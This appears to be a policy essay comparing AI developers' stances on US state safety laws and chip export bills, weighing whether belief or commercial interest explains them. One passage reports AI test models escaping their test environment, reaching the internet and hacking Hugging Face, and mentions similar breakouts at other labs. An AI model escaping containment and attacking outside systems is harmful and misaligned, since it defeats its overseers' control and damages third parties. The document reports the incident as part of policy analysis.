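New York's legislature passed its Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, while California was still debating SB 53. The two bills were similar, but New York's was stricter on some points. It would have given developers 72 hours to report a critical incident and set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes before signing it. According to KPMG, these were meant to align the act with many of the provisions of California's law. OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the act after she signed it, according to press reports.

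This praise deserves little weight, because a developer could use most of its Californian safety framework in New York too.

Illinois went further in 2026 with SB 315, which requires developers to hire an outside auditor once a year. *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown* (Ryan, 2026) explains that the auditor mainly checks whether a developer has followed its own safety guidelines and made the legally required disclosures. A developer with weak guidelines could therefore pass. OpenAI endorsed the bill, although it required the kind of audits that California's legislators had removed from SB 53 a year earlier to satisfy opponents.

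*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of the three states' laws by the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, found that all three rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. It considers compulsory transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* also sees signs of an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks. So by the middle of 2026 the think tanks and the leading developers were arguing about who should check frontier developers' disclosures, with little argument over whether to require any.

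An earlier Illinois bill may be more informative about the companies than SB 315. According to press reports from spring 2026, it would have shielded developers from liability for certain catastrophic harms if they had published safety reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. OpenAI reportedly supported the bill and Anthropic opposed it. The shield would have protected Anthropic too, so a company interested only in its own legal costs would have had no reason to oppose it. But a cautious developer expects to need a shield less than a careless one does, and so gains less from it, so Anthropic might have opposed the bill to keep an advantage over its competitors or to protect its reputation.

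### Massachusetts and SB 813

In July 2026 the Massachusetts Senate added frontier AI rules to an economic development bill. The rules would require a yearly compliance audit similar to the one in Illinois. They would also require an independent evaluator to judge, at least once every 120 days, how dangerous a developer's models were, which no state had required before.

Under the Massachusetts Senate (2026) amendment, a large developer would have to publish a risk report at least every 180 days, estimating how much risk remained after its safeguards. The report would have to cover the developer's released models and any materially more capable models it used internally. Within 30 days of each report, the developer would have to engage an outside evaluator, who would get access to unredacted documents and the developer's most capable models. The evaluator would say whether it disagreed with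 the report, assess how far the models could automate AI research, and publish its findings with limited redactions. Unless the state found other funding, the developer could pay the evaluator at market rates, but the fee could not depend on the result.

Massachusetts would differ from Illinois in more than the number of checks a year, which would be three or four instead of one. An Illinois auditor checks whether the company did what it promised, whereas a Massachusetts evaluator would judge whether the promises were good enough. But as Ryan points out, Massachusetts could not use the findings to stop a company from developing a model. SB 1047 would have let California go to court over a dangerous model, while Massachusetts would rely on embarrassment, or perhaps customers, to put pressure on the company.

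Anthropic called the Massachusetts proposal the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reported that the company disagreed with other big technology firms about it. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*, which summarizes that report, lists OpenAI and Google among the opponents, and the campaign groups Encode and Secure AI Project among the supporters. Both groups had sponsored SB 53. Anthropic has therefore sided with them in two states, on bills that imposed very different costs, which fits the ACF's account of allies better than a single shared endorsement would. But two bills in two years are a short record, and public support for the same text doesn't show how much the three coordinated.

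On 9 September 2026 Newsom signed California's SB 813, which sets criteria for designating independent organisations to verify AI systems, and a companion bill, AB 1405, which requires a state registry of AI auditors by 2029. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reported that OpenAI supported both. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them because it feared that California would end up with its own auditing standards while national and international ones were still developing. Supporting SB 813 committed a developer to fairly little, because a law about who may conduct audits does not by itself require anyone to commission more of them.

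The table shows the positions of the main companies and the trade associations. An asterisk marks a position known mainly from press reports, and a dash means the position is unclear.

| Bill | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta | xAI | Trade associations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California (vetoed 2024) | Sought amendments, then cautiously favourable | Opposed | Opposed* | Opposed* | Musk favoured it personally | Opposed* |
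| SB 53, California (2025) | Supported before passage | Not in the register; opposed* | Not in the register | Not in the register; praised after signing* | Not in the register | Opposed, or opposed unless amended |
| RAISE Act, New York (2025) | Praised after signing* | Praised after signing* | – | – | – | – |
| SB 315, Illinois (2026) | – | Supported* | – | – | – | – |
| Massachusetts proposal (2026) | Supports | Opposes; wants yearly audits instead | Opposes* | – | – | – |
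| SB 813, California (2026) | – | Supported* | – | – | – | Business Software Alliance opposed |

### Why OpenAI moved

OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in 2024 and, according to press reports, SB 53 in 2025. In 2026 it endorsed SB 315 and SB 813, and in August it asked California to make SB 53 stricter. It might have learned something new about the dangers of AI, yielded to public pressure, or decided that it could accept state laws if they were uniform.

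The best case for new evidence as the reason a company changed its position is OpenAI's request to amend California's SB 53. Constantin recounts that in late July 2026, two models OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment, reached the open internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident fell outside the law's disclosure rules, but OpenAI revealed it voluntarily. About a month later, the company asked for an amendment to cover models still in training or evaluation. Developers would have to monitor such models for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information.

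The request matches the incident so closely that a connection is hard to doubt. But an incident can give a company a reason to change its position without changing its beliefs about risk in general. OpenAI was already rewriting its own safety rules because of the hack, so it would probably have done much of this monitoring anyway. Anthropic and Meta had disclosed similar breakouts within days, and the amendment would have applied to them too. It would have made OpenAI's new practice a legal requirement for its competitors, much as SB 53 had done with the older practices of several companies.

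The Hugging Face incident also cannot explain the endorsement of SB 315, which came before it. It did not lead OpenAI to accept outside evaluations either. Ryan reported the company's objections to the Massachusetts proposal on 20 August, and OpenAI published its request to California the next day. A developer that had just discovered it could not contain its own test models might have welcomed an evaluator with access to its most capable ones. OpenAI could reply that it would catch an escape sooner through constant monitoring than an evaluator would by visiting every four months. That is true, but the Massachusetts proposal would have added the visits without preventing the monitoring.

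OpenAI's stated preference for uniform rules explains more of the record. The company has described its approach as "reverse federalism", in which states pass matching laws that together become a national standard while Congress fails to act. SB 315 could serve as the model for it. In August letters to Massachusetts legislators, OpenAI suggested a requirement similar to the one in Illinois and warned against "fragmented oversight". Donnie Fowler, who heads its state policy work, told Ryan that inconsistent rules only create confusion.

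Developers benefit from uniformity because complying with four different laws takes more work than complying with one. The states have tried to provide some uniformity. According to Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026), California, New York and Illinois let developers meet certain state duties by complying with a substantially equivalent federal standard.

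Yet OpenAI did not always choose uniformity. If California had granted its request, SB 53 would have covered incidents that the laws in New York and Illinois might not. OpenAI also supported SB 813, the sort of state-specific regime that the Business Software Alliance objected to. Other states could have made the rules uniform by copying Massachusetts, but OpenAI asked Massachusetts to copy Illinois. The company seems to want the rules to be moderate as well as uniform.

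Public pressure probably explains why OpenAI came to accept state standards at all. In 2024 it could still hope to avoid state laws by opposing the bills. Congress then rejected a ten-year ban on state AI laws in 2025, and a later attempt to attach preemption to a defence bill also failed. PYMNTS notes that these failures weakened the industry's case that states should not regulate AI, and that legislators increasingly saw fighting the industry as a way to win votes. When further state laws became likely whatever OpenAI did, its best option was to help choose which ones passed.

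This fits the interest account's description of strategic support. A yearly audit is worse for a developer than no audit, but better than an evaluation every four months. On this reading, OpenAI could have come to support a moderate bill between 2024 and 2026 without changing its mind about AI risk, because the likely alternative had become harsher. This reading also predicts that OpenAI would become less enthusiastic about SB 315 if Congress overrode state laws without replacing them.

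Some evidence counts against a purely strategic explanation. On the day Newsom signed SB 813, OpenAI also urged Congress to adopt mandatory national safety requirements based on models' capabilities, though it had no obligation to. The company presumably includes people who were alarmed by the events of July and people who wanted to avoid a harsher law, and its position may satisfy both. The evidence from the incident probably influenced what OpenAI asked for in California, but pressure and the wish for a moderate common standard better explain the general direction in which its position moved.

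### Was the Massachusetts proposal costly for Anthropic?

Anthropic's support for the proposal is stronger evidence of its beliefs if the proposal would cost Anthropic more than it would cost its competitors. It would in some respects but not in others.

The evaluators' fees would probably be similar for every large developer, since the duties are the same. Only a handful of developers would have to pay them. *马州AI严审令OpenAI不满 Anthropic大力支持* (2026), a short notice on the Chinese financial site 中财网, states that the proposal covers only AI labs with annual revenue above $500 million and allows fines of up to $3 million. A fixed fee would matter less to Google than to Anthropic or OpenAI, which have less revenue, but it would be a small expense for all three. The fees therefore give them little reason to support or oppose the bill.

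Preparing for the evaluations might be cheaper for Anthropic than for some competitors. It told California's legislators in 2025 that it already published detailed documents about each model and a policy on how it evaluates and reduces risks. Since early 2026, that policy has also provided for regular risk reports, and the Massachusetts evaluators would start from such a report. A competitor without one would have to write it from scratch, although OpenAI and Google could draw on the safety policies they already publish.

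Delay could be the largest burden. OpenAI warned that frequent reviews would slow the release of cybersecurity models that might protect people from the risks that worried legislators. Fowler compared the Illinois audit to a yearly car inspection, and the Massachusetts evaluation to taking the engine apart and putting it back together. But the amendment does not require a developer to wait for an evaluation before releasing a model, and its deadlines are counted from the risk reports and the previous evaluation. A developer might still delay a release if its safety staff were busy answering evaluators' questions, or if it did not want a critical report to appear the following week. These delays would affect Anthropic too, and there is no sign in the text that its delays would be shorter.

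An evaluator could also announce that a company had understated a risk, and the company could do little about it. A developer that expected to do well would fear this less, and might even welcome a published comparison with its competitors. The proposal would let the state's attorney general rate the evaluators, so a developer could show customers a favourable report from a highly rated one. In August 2026 OpenAI had particular reason to worry about what an outsider would find, but Anthropic had disclosed a breakout of its own. Anthropic also has more to lose from a bad report than Google does, because its reputation depends more on safety.

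The proposal probably would not cost Anthropic more than its competitors, but these considerations do not make a good case that Anthropic expected to profit by burdening OpenAI. In the earlier example of raising rivals' costs, the rival's cost had to be more than four times the developer's own. Fees would not produce such a gap, and staff time probably would not either. The gap could arise only from a large difference in delays or bad publicity, or if Anthropic already did so much of what the proposal requires that its own extra cost was close to nothing.

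That last possibility is the most serious objection to treating the endorsement as a sacrifice. But a similar objection applied much more strongly to SB 53, since every leading developer already did most of what that bill required. In Massachusetts, two companies with comparable resources considered the same duties and decided they did not want them. Suppose a company moved by belief would support the proposal with a probability of 0.8, and one moved by interest with a probability of 0.4, because it might gain in reputation. Starting from 50 percent, the endorsement raises the probability of belief to 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.20), or 67 percent. The earlier figure, for a bill that codifies current practice, was 56 percent. The new numbers are guesses too, but it seems right that endorsing the Massachusetts proposal is stronger evidence of belief than endorsing a bill of that kind.

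Another reason not to put the figure higher is that Anthropic could immediately gain credit for supporting the proposal but will bear the cost only if it becomes law. Mendelsohn (2026) reports in *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* that the House passed its version of the economic development bill by 148 votes to 2 without any frontier AI provisions. Negotiators from both chambers have been working on a compromise since the end of July and were still stuck in early December. The whole bill will die if they do not finish by 5 January 2027.

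Suppose the law would cost Anthropic $10 million, and its endorsement raised the chance of passage from 30 to 35 percent. The expected cost of endorsing would be 5 percent of $10 million, or $500,000. A company could easily think goodwill among safety researchers and officials was worth that price, even if it cared little about the evaluations. If Anthropic lobbied hard enough to change the odds much more, its expected cost would rise and its support would be more convincing. Its employees also gave more than $64,000 to Massachusetts candidates and political committees while legislators were considering the rules (Beale 2026, *Anthropic Employees Donate Over $64,000 To Massachusetts State Campaigns*). This suggests that they cared about the state's politics, but doesn't show why.

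### Consistency and private positions

Anthropic hesitated over SB 1047, supported the much lighter SB 53 and then supported the heavier Massachusetts proposal. These positions look more consistent when the bills are compared by who decides whether a model is safe enough to release than when they are compared only by strictness. SB 1047 would have given the state a say in that decision, while SB 53 and the Massachusetts proposal leave it to the developer and require the developer to reveal more about how it decides. Anthropic made the same distinction in its letter on SB 53, where it praised disclosure and criticised the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the earlier bill.

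A company could hold this view on principle, since legislators may get detailed technical rules wrong and cannot easily correct them. The view is also convenient for a company that sells AI models. Neither SB 53 nor the Massachusetts proposal therefore shows how Anthropic would respond to a law that let officials block one of its releases.

Anthropic's own draft of a federal bill leaked in October 2026. Safety advocates said that it would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the company would rewrite part of it. The draft makes it less likely that Anthropic and the safety groups agree about everything that matters, however well they have worked together on disclosure. It would be unfair to conclude that Anthropic was insincere in Massachusetts, where nobody proposed that the state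 should stop models.

OpenAI's private and public statements match more closely than its critics might expect. Its letters to Massachusetts legislators asked for the same yearly audits that its officials recommended in the press. It very probably did want those audits, although a company hoping to avoid something stricter could have made the same statements. There is less to compare for Google. It does not appear in the register on SB 53 and then, according to press reports, it opposed the Massachusetts proposal, which had heavier duties. Cost alone easily explains that pattern, but a company that considered frequent evaluations useless would have behaved the same way.

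## Cloud providers against chipmakers on export limits

Chip exports allow a clearer comparison than the state bills, because within a few months Congress took up one bill that favoured the big cloud providers and another that threatened part of their business. Both would have limited China's access to computing power. An ally had reason to support both if it cared mainly about China, but only the first if it cared mainly about its own data centres.

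### What the GAIN AI Act required

The GAIN AI Act favoured the cloud providers. Three Republican and three Democratic senators introduced it as a separate bill in November 2025, after the Senate put an earlier version into its annual defence bill. The U.S. Senate's *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025) would have required a licence to sell advanced data-centre chips to any buyer in a "country of concern", or to any company whose ultimate parent had its headquarters in one. Brookings counts about two dozen such countries, including China.

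Suppose Nvidia wanted to sell 10,000 chips to a Chinese internet company. It would first have had to offer them publicly and give American buyers at least 15 business days to ask for them. If an American company asked for 4,000, Nvidia would have had to give that company priority, as long as the buyer took real steps to complete the purchase within another 15 business days. After about six weeks, Nvidia could have applied for a licence to send the other 6,000 to China.

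Nvidia would also have had to certify in its application that it had no backlog of American orders for the same or comparable chips, that it could not foresee the sale causing one within 12 months, and that it was not giving foreign buyers better terms. The Commerce Department would have had to refuse the licence if the application lacked this certification.

The backlog rule could have blocked many more sales than the right of first refusal. A backlog meant a documented American order that the chipmaker could not fill within normal delivery times, and a single such order would apparently have been enough to trigger the rule. But, as Brookings complained, it was unclear what counted as normal. If customers were used to waiting a year for chips, Nvidia could have argued that a year's wait was not a backlog.

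Another part of the bill would have made it easier to build data centres abroad. An American company that the government designated as "trusted" could have installed advanced chips outside the countries of concern without the usual licence, as long as it kept ownership and control of them. The company would have had to secure its sites, complete yearly audits or attestations, and keep at least half of its computing power in the United States. Owners from countries of concern could have held no more than 10 percent of the company. Amazon and Microsoft could probably have met these conditions more easily than a smaller company that built mostly overseas.

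The table shows what the main clauses would probably have meant for each company.

| Clause | Nvidia | Amazon and Microsoft | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right of first refusal | Delays, and perhaps lower prices in China | First claim on chips meant for China | More computing power to rent, and less for Chinese rivals |
| No American backlog | Few or no sales to China while chips are scarce | Strong position while they have unfilled orders | Same benefits as above |
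| No better terms for foreign buyers | No discounts to win Chinese customers | Chinese competitors cannot get cheaper chips | Little effect |
| Exemption for trusted companies | Easier sales to approved customers abroad | Faster building abroad, and an advantage over companies without approval | More capacity at its suppliers' foreign sites |
| Exemption for chips made only for internal use | No benefit, since it sells its chips | May cover some chips of their own design | Little effect |

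The bill also barred officials from choosing between American buyers who wanted the same chips. It would have given start-ups and universities priority over Chinese companies but not over Amazon.

### The case for and against

Microsoft and Anthropic supported the GAIN AI Act, as did Amazon in private, while Google and Meta took no public side. The White House sided with Nvidia against it. Akin's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act* (2025) describes how David Sacks urged Republican senators in September 2025 to drop the bill.

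Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) had sent its letter to the Senate jointly with American Compass, a conservative group. They argued that chips for China use the same scarce memory and packaging capacity as chips for Americans, so even a weaker chip made for the Chinese market lengthens the wait for American buyers. Nvidia had said publicly that supply was ample, but in August Huang had told investors that everything was sold out. ARI and American Compass also pointed out that if chips were plentiful, the bill would hardly hurt Nvidia, because it could serve every American buyer and then sell to China.

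That is a good argument, but it leaves out the burden of complying. CSIS's *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness* warned that paperwork and government review could delay deliveries even without a shortage, and that Huawei would take the orders in the meantime. It also objected that the bill covered weaker chips that Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier export rules, and argued that rationing them was protectionism and did nothing for national security. Tom's Hardware reported that Nvidia saw no evidence that American buyers were failing to get advanced chips on time.

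Brookings thought the right of first refusal would lower the price of American chips, because a Chinese buyer would offer less for a deal it might lose at the last minute. The bill would have reduced this problem by not requiring chipmakers to disclose customers' names, prices or delivery schedules, but competitors would still have learned from the public notice that a sale was pending.

Brookings also quoted two executives whose remarks make the cloud companies' support harder to explain. In October 2025 Amazon's chief executive said that its bottleneck might be electrical power, though he thought it could later become chips. Microsoft's finance chief said that the company had been short of space or power and not really of processors. If so, a better place in the queue was worth less to them than one would expect, and the exemption for trusted companies may have mattered more. They may also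 have expected the chip shortage to return. (Brookings discloses that both companies are donors, so their money evidently did not settle its view of a bill they supported.)

Nvidia spent $3.5 million on lobbying in 2025, according to investingLive, which described a heavy effort against the bill. Senator Jim Banks, the bill's lead sponsor, later put the figure at $5 million. Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Nvidia still made $2.4 billion in China from less advanced chips in a single quarter of 2026. Five million dollars is about 0.2 percent of that, so lobbying was worthwhile even if it only slightly improved the chance of keeping such sales.

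### Chips, China and a risky race

The bill's supporters had at least three possible reasons for backing it: to get chips for themselves, to give America an advantage over China, or to slow the race towards dangerous AI systems. The bill served the first aim best, because once Americans had all the chips they wanted, Chinese companies could have bought the rest. Somebody who thought Chinese access to advanced chips was dangerous would have preferred a ban.

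The bill was an even odder way to slow a race, because it would have moved chips from Chinese developers to American ones without reducing the total, so American developers could have gone faster. A safety advocate could still support it in the hope that a bigger lead would let American companies be more careful. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has given another reason for chip limits, which is that they make it harder to train models beyond the reach of American law.

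ARI and American Compass made neither argument in their letter to the Senate. They wrote about supply, competitiveness and national security, and did not mention catastrophic risks from AI. Groups with a social purpose could apparently talk about business freely, as the German munitions campaigners did, so the letter is poor evidence of why their members cared about chips.

Different amendments would have divided the supporters in different ways. Removing the exemption for trusted companies would have taken a valuable benefit from Amazon and Microsoft without affecting supporters whose concern was China. ARI could have welcomed a rule reserving some chips for start-ups and universities, while the largest buyers complained. An exemption for weaker chips would have addressed one of CSIS's objections and pleased Nvidia, but disappointed those who wanted China to have less computing power of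 any kind.

A complete ban on sales to China would probably have divided cloud providers and chipmakers less. The right of first refusal put American buyers ahead only of buyers from countries of concern. If nobody could sell to those countries, the chips would have been available to everyone else anyway, and a cloud company would have lost little as long as it kept its exemption abroad.

The text became narrower during 2025. An amendment printed in the Congressional Record (2025) on 2 September would have required a licence to export advanced chips anywhere outside certain groups of allied countries. By November, the requirement covered only countries of concern and companies with parent companies there. The later version was better for Nvidia but worse for anyone who feared that chips would reach China through third countries.

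### Defeat in 2025

In October 2025 the Senate passed its defence bill, including the GAIN AI Act, by 77 votes to 20, according to Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* (2025). The House version had no comparable provision, so negotiators had to decide whether to keep the Act. Huang met President Trump and members of Congress in Washington on 3 December. Within days, negotiators had left the measure out.

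TTNews' *Nvidia's Lobbying Pays Off in AI Export Fight* describes this as a defeat for Microsoft and Amazon, as well as for AI safety advocates and politicians who favour a hard line on China. The White House had lobbied for Nvidia's position. Microsoft and Amazon are two of Nvidia's largest customers, but they could not prevail against the president, and one of them had been unwilling to oppose Nvidia in public.

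### When the clouds' interest reversed

The Remote Access Security Act was the bill that threatened the cloud providers. American export rules restrict the sale of advanced chips, but a Chinese company can rent time on the same chips over the internet. The Commerce Department has held since 2009 that its powers do not cover cloud services, according to *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, an analysis by the think tank IAPS. IAPS estimated that renting could increase China's access to computing power by at least 60 percent in 2026.

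The act would let the department regulate such access. The House passed it on 12 January 2026, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. That February, ARI urged senators to make it a priority in its *Remote Access Security Act Letter to Senate* (2026). ARI therefore supported this bill, which could take customers away from the cloud providers, as well as the one that would have given them chips.

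The cloud providers had strong commercial reasons to treat the two bills differently. Under the GAIN AI Act, a Chinese developer that could no longer buy Nvidia's chips would have had more reason to rent them, possibly from Amazon or Microsoft. The cloud companies could have gained both the chips and the customer, but the Remote Access Security Act would threaten their rentals to Chinese developers.

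Their main trade association, the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), warned senators in a September 2025 letter that the bill could make American companies less competitive and needed at least more refinement (ITI, 2025). ITI's members include Amazon, Nvidia and, according to AppleInsider, Microsoft.

This is suggestive, but Microsoft had just shown that a member could hold its own position on exports. It is also unclear how much business the large American cloud providers would lose. At a Senate hearing in December 2026, the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, spoke of reports that Chinese developers were using American chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). If smaller foreign operators owned most of those chips, strict rules might help Amazon by raising its rivals'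 costs.

A milder bill followed in June 2026. *Gottheimer, Moolenaar Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Close Loophole* (2026), a press release from Rep. Josh Gottheimer's office, named Amazon, Microsoft and Google as companies through which an adversary could rent restricted chips. But the bill would let cloud providers report suspected misuse voluntarily, according to IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). A cloud company could therefore endorse the bill with almost no effect on its business.

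### Tracking chips

The Chip Security Act would put the burden back on chipmakers by requiring a way to check where advanced chips are after they leave the country. A House committee approved it by voice vote in March 2026, a week after prosecutors charged a co-founder of Super Micro Computer with diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers (Bloomberg Government, *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case*, 2026). The CAIS Action Fund, an AI safety group, supports the bill and argues that companies could use on-site audits where remote tracking is impractical.

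The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, recalled Nvidia representatives telling him in technical discussions that they could of course do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026).

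If Foster is right, any opposition Nvidia had to the bill was not really about feasibility. But Foster supports the bill, Nvidia put nothing in writing, and the company did not respond to requests for comment. The association also represents other chipmakers, which may find tracking harder, so it may have sincerely objected on feasibility grounds even if Nvidia did not.

### Who was still there in 2026

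By July 2026, senators planned to add the Chip Security Act to the next defence bill along with the AI Overwatch Act and the MATCH Act, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Sen. Jim Banks's office. The AI Overwatch Act limits chip sales to China, and the MATCH Act is meant to make allies restrict sales of chipmaking equipment. The fight looked much like the one in 2025, except that the cloud companies no longer visibly supported the restrictions.

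ITI asked Congress to remove all three bills and described its opposition as a broad consensus of its members, although Microsoft's and Amazon's positions are unclear. Anthropic supported the bills and left ITI over them. *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026) reports that Nvidia and its competitor AMD lobbied the White House to remove or soften the provisions.

Anthropic and the advocacy groups kept working for export limits after the GAIN AI Act failed, but the cloud companies did not do so publicly. Their apparent silence does not quite fit a simple interest in getting more chips, since a ban on sales to China should have helped them as buyers. They may have thought that their supply was now secure, or that another quarrel with Nvidia was not worth the trouble. The package also came to include limits on remote access, which may have discouraged them from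 supporting it.

In November 2026, lawmakers and advocates expected the bills to have a better chance of passing after news reports that Huang had had a relationship with a suspected Chinese intelligence agent, according to Reuters' *Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access* (2026). Huang told senators that he had never given her sensitive or confidential information.

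On 3 December Scott approved adding the three bills to the defence package, which Congress had yet to pass. Faisal explains that the bills would stop sales of chips like Nvidia's Blackwell processors to China for at least 18 months, require tracking or inventory checks, and address Chinese firms' remote access to data centres abroad. The package therefore combined a limit that could help the cloud companies with one that could hurt them.

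Nvidia's tone had changed by then. In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) wrote that America should always have access to the most advanced chips first, which is very close to the idea behind the GAIN AI Act. Banks remarked at the hearing that Nvidia had fought his bill and now seemed to support it.

Nvidia also had less to lose. It had stopped selling the more powerful H200 chips to China and had told investors to expect no revenue there. Days before the hearing, it announced that smaller cloud companies abroad would have to use its tracking software. A legal duty to track chips would therefore cost Nvidia less than before, and it would require AMD to do something similar. Nvidia's position changed after its stakes did, as the interest account predicts, but the company was also under intense public suspicion, which might lead a company to endorse the principle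 regardless of its sales forecast.

### Nvidia and Microsoft invest in Anthropic

Anthropic's commercial interests changed as well, and much more suddenly. On 18 November 2025, five days after the Wall Street Journal described which companies supported and opposed the GAIN AI Act, Nvidia and Microsoft announced that they would invest in Anthropic. This was a natural experiment of sorts, because Anthropic gained a financial tie to Nvidia, the main opponent of chip limits, while the evidence about China stayed much the same. If Anthropic had wanted to please its new investor, it could have stopped speaking publicly about export limits.

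Anthropic continued to support tighter chip controls after the investment. It had asked the White House for them in March 2025, according to Export Compliance Daily's *AI Firm Calls on Trump to Tighten Chip Controls* (2025). Axios' *Anthropic CEO's Hill blitz boosts China chip ban* (2026) reports that Amodei discussed chip exports with senators in February 2026, less than three months after the investment. In July he called for an end to American chip sales to China. By September, the company was leaving ITI because of the group's efforts to block the three bills, Curi (2026) reported in *Anthropic breaks from major tech group over chips*.

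Anthropic probably lost a useful ally by leaving ITI, though it also got publicity for its position. ITI had defended Anthropic only six months earlier, when the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk, according to Reuters' *Big tech group supports Anthropic in Pentagon fight* (2026).

The experiment is still weak. Nvidia knew Anthropic's views when it invested, and may have wanted a large customer more than a political ally. Microsoft had supported the GAIN AI Act, so the two new investors did not want the same policy. Amazon, another major backer, designs its own chips, which may have made Anthropic less afraid of displeasing Nvidia.

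A bigger problem is that Anthropic also has a commercial interest in export limits, because Chinese developers compete with it and need American chips. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model that ranked above most American ones and that anyone could download. Liu Shaoshan, a director at an AI institute in Shenzhen, suggested that Amodei wanted restrictions to protect Anthropic from such models, according to *Anthropic CEO Criticized Over Anti-China AI Stance* (2026). The threat from Chinese rivals may well have grown after the investment, and Anthropic's position could have stayed the same because that threat outweighed the new tie to Nvidia.

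Suppose an observer thinks it equally likely that Anthropic acts from belief in the danger, from a wish to hold back Chinese rivals, or from a wish to please its suppliers and investors. A believer might keep its position after the investment with a probability of 0.9, a company worried about its rivals with 0.8, and a company eager to please Nvidia with 0.3. Given that the position did not change, the probabilities of the three motives are then 45, 40 and 15 percent. These numbers are guesses, but they show why an unchanged position is evidence against the wish to please suppliers and investors, yet barely helps to distinguish belief in the danger from worry about rivals.

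Anthropic's position on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, is more useful evidence of its motives. A company that mainly wanted protection from Chinese rivals could have asked the government to ban their models from the American market. Amodei wrote in July 2026 that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and that protectionist bans would not address his most serious concerns, according to *Dario Amodei Says He's Not Against Open Models, He's Against Selling Chips* (2026). He argued that a ban would mostly restrict legitimate American businesses, which were unlikely to misuse the models.

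This counts somewhat in favour of belief. But Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI had all signed a letter against premature restrictions on open models, so a call from Anthropic for a ban would have been very unpopular. Amodei also wanted compulsory safety tests for all models and a crackdown on companies that train their models on the output of others, and both could burden his Chinese competitors. The evidence for belief would be much stronger if Anthropic lobbied just as hard to keep American chips out of China after Chinese models had stopped taking its customers.

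## How coalitions of convenience end: climate and tobacco

The cloud companies that backed export limits in 2025 had stopped talking about them publicly by the following summer, and nobody outside the companies knows exactly why. AI policy is so new that few of its alliances have ended. Climate and tobacco policy have several that have ended, and the dates when members joined and left are known. In two of them, companies worked with groups that had long campaigned against their industries.

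### When a member should stay

Suppose a company belongs to a coalition that wants a law. The law is worth *G* to the company. It will pass with probability *p* if the company leaves and *p* + *d* if it stays. Membership costs *c*, which covers dues, staff time and any embarrassment, and the company could get *o* elsewhere by leaving, perhaps because an opponent has offered it a better deal. Staying is then worth (*p* + *d*)*G* − *c* and leaving is worth *pG* + *o*, so the company should stay if

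*d* × *G* > *c* + *o*.

If the law is worth 100 to the company and membership costs 4, a company with no outside offer stays when its membership raises the law's chance of passing by 10 percentage points, because the expected gain of 10 exceeds the cost. If its membership raises that chance by only 3 points, it leaves, because the expected gain of 3 is less than the cost. In the first case, an outside offer worth 7 would also draw it away, because staying yields a net gain of only 6.

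The overall chance of passage, *p*, has dropped out of the calculation. A company can therefore sensibly stay in a coalition that will probably lose, as long as its own membership matters, or leave one that is sure to win. In practice, a member makes little difference when a bill is very likely to pass or very likely to fail. Most bills in the US Senate need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, so a company that can win over two senators matters a great deal to a bill with 58 votes and hardly at all to one with 45 or 70.

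Shared beliefs affect the condition in two ways. An ally that cares about the law's effects on everybody, and not just on its own finances, values the outcome more. If the law is worth 200 to that ally, a difference of 3 points is worth 6, and the ally stays in the case where the company left. Beliefs can also give an ally more to lose by leaving. A campaign group that leaves the coalition may lose donors and staff. If that loss amounts to 2, the group compares 3 + 2 with 4 and stays, even if the law is worth only 100 to it.

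The condition assumes that a member affects only whether the law passes. But companies often join to influence what the law says, and membership is most valuable to them during drafting.

### Oil companies and environmentalists

The U.S. Climate Action Partnership (USCAP) launched publicly in January 2007. It wanted Congress to cap greenhouse gas emissions and let companies trade permits to emit them. It brought together some 30 businesses and environmental organisations, according to Petroleum News' *BP, Conoco drop out of USCAP; Shell stays* (2010). Members included Shell, the electricity company Duke Energy, the Environmental Defense Fund and the Natural Resources Defense Council. ConocoPhillips joined in April 2007 and acknowledged that burning fossil fuels was contributing to climate change, so the oil company's public position on the cause of the problem matched the environmentalists'.

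They also agreed easily on a target because it was so loose. When the National Wildlife Federation (2007) joined in May, it reported that USCAP wanted to cut emissions by 10 to 30 percent within 15 years. For an oil refiner, a 10 percent cut is very different from a 30 percent cut. The members then spent two years turning such principles into a detailed plan, including how many permits each industry would get, and published it on 15 January 2009. In *Naming the Problem*, the political scientist Theda Skocpol (2013) dates the federation's departure to early 2009, about a year before any oil company left.

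In June 2009 the House passed a bill modelled on the plan, by 219 votes to 212. On 16 February 2010 BP, ConocoPhillips and the equipment maker Caterpillar announced they would not renew their membership.

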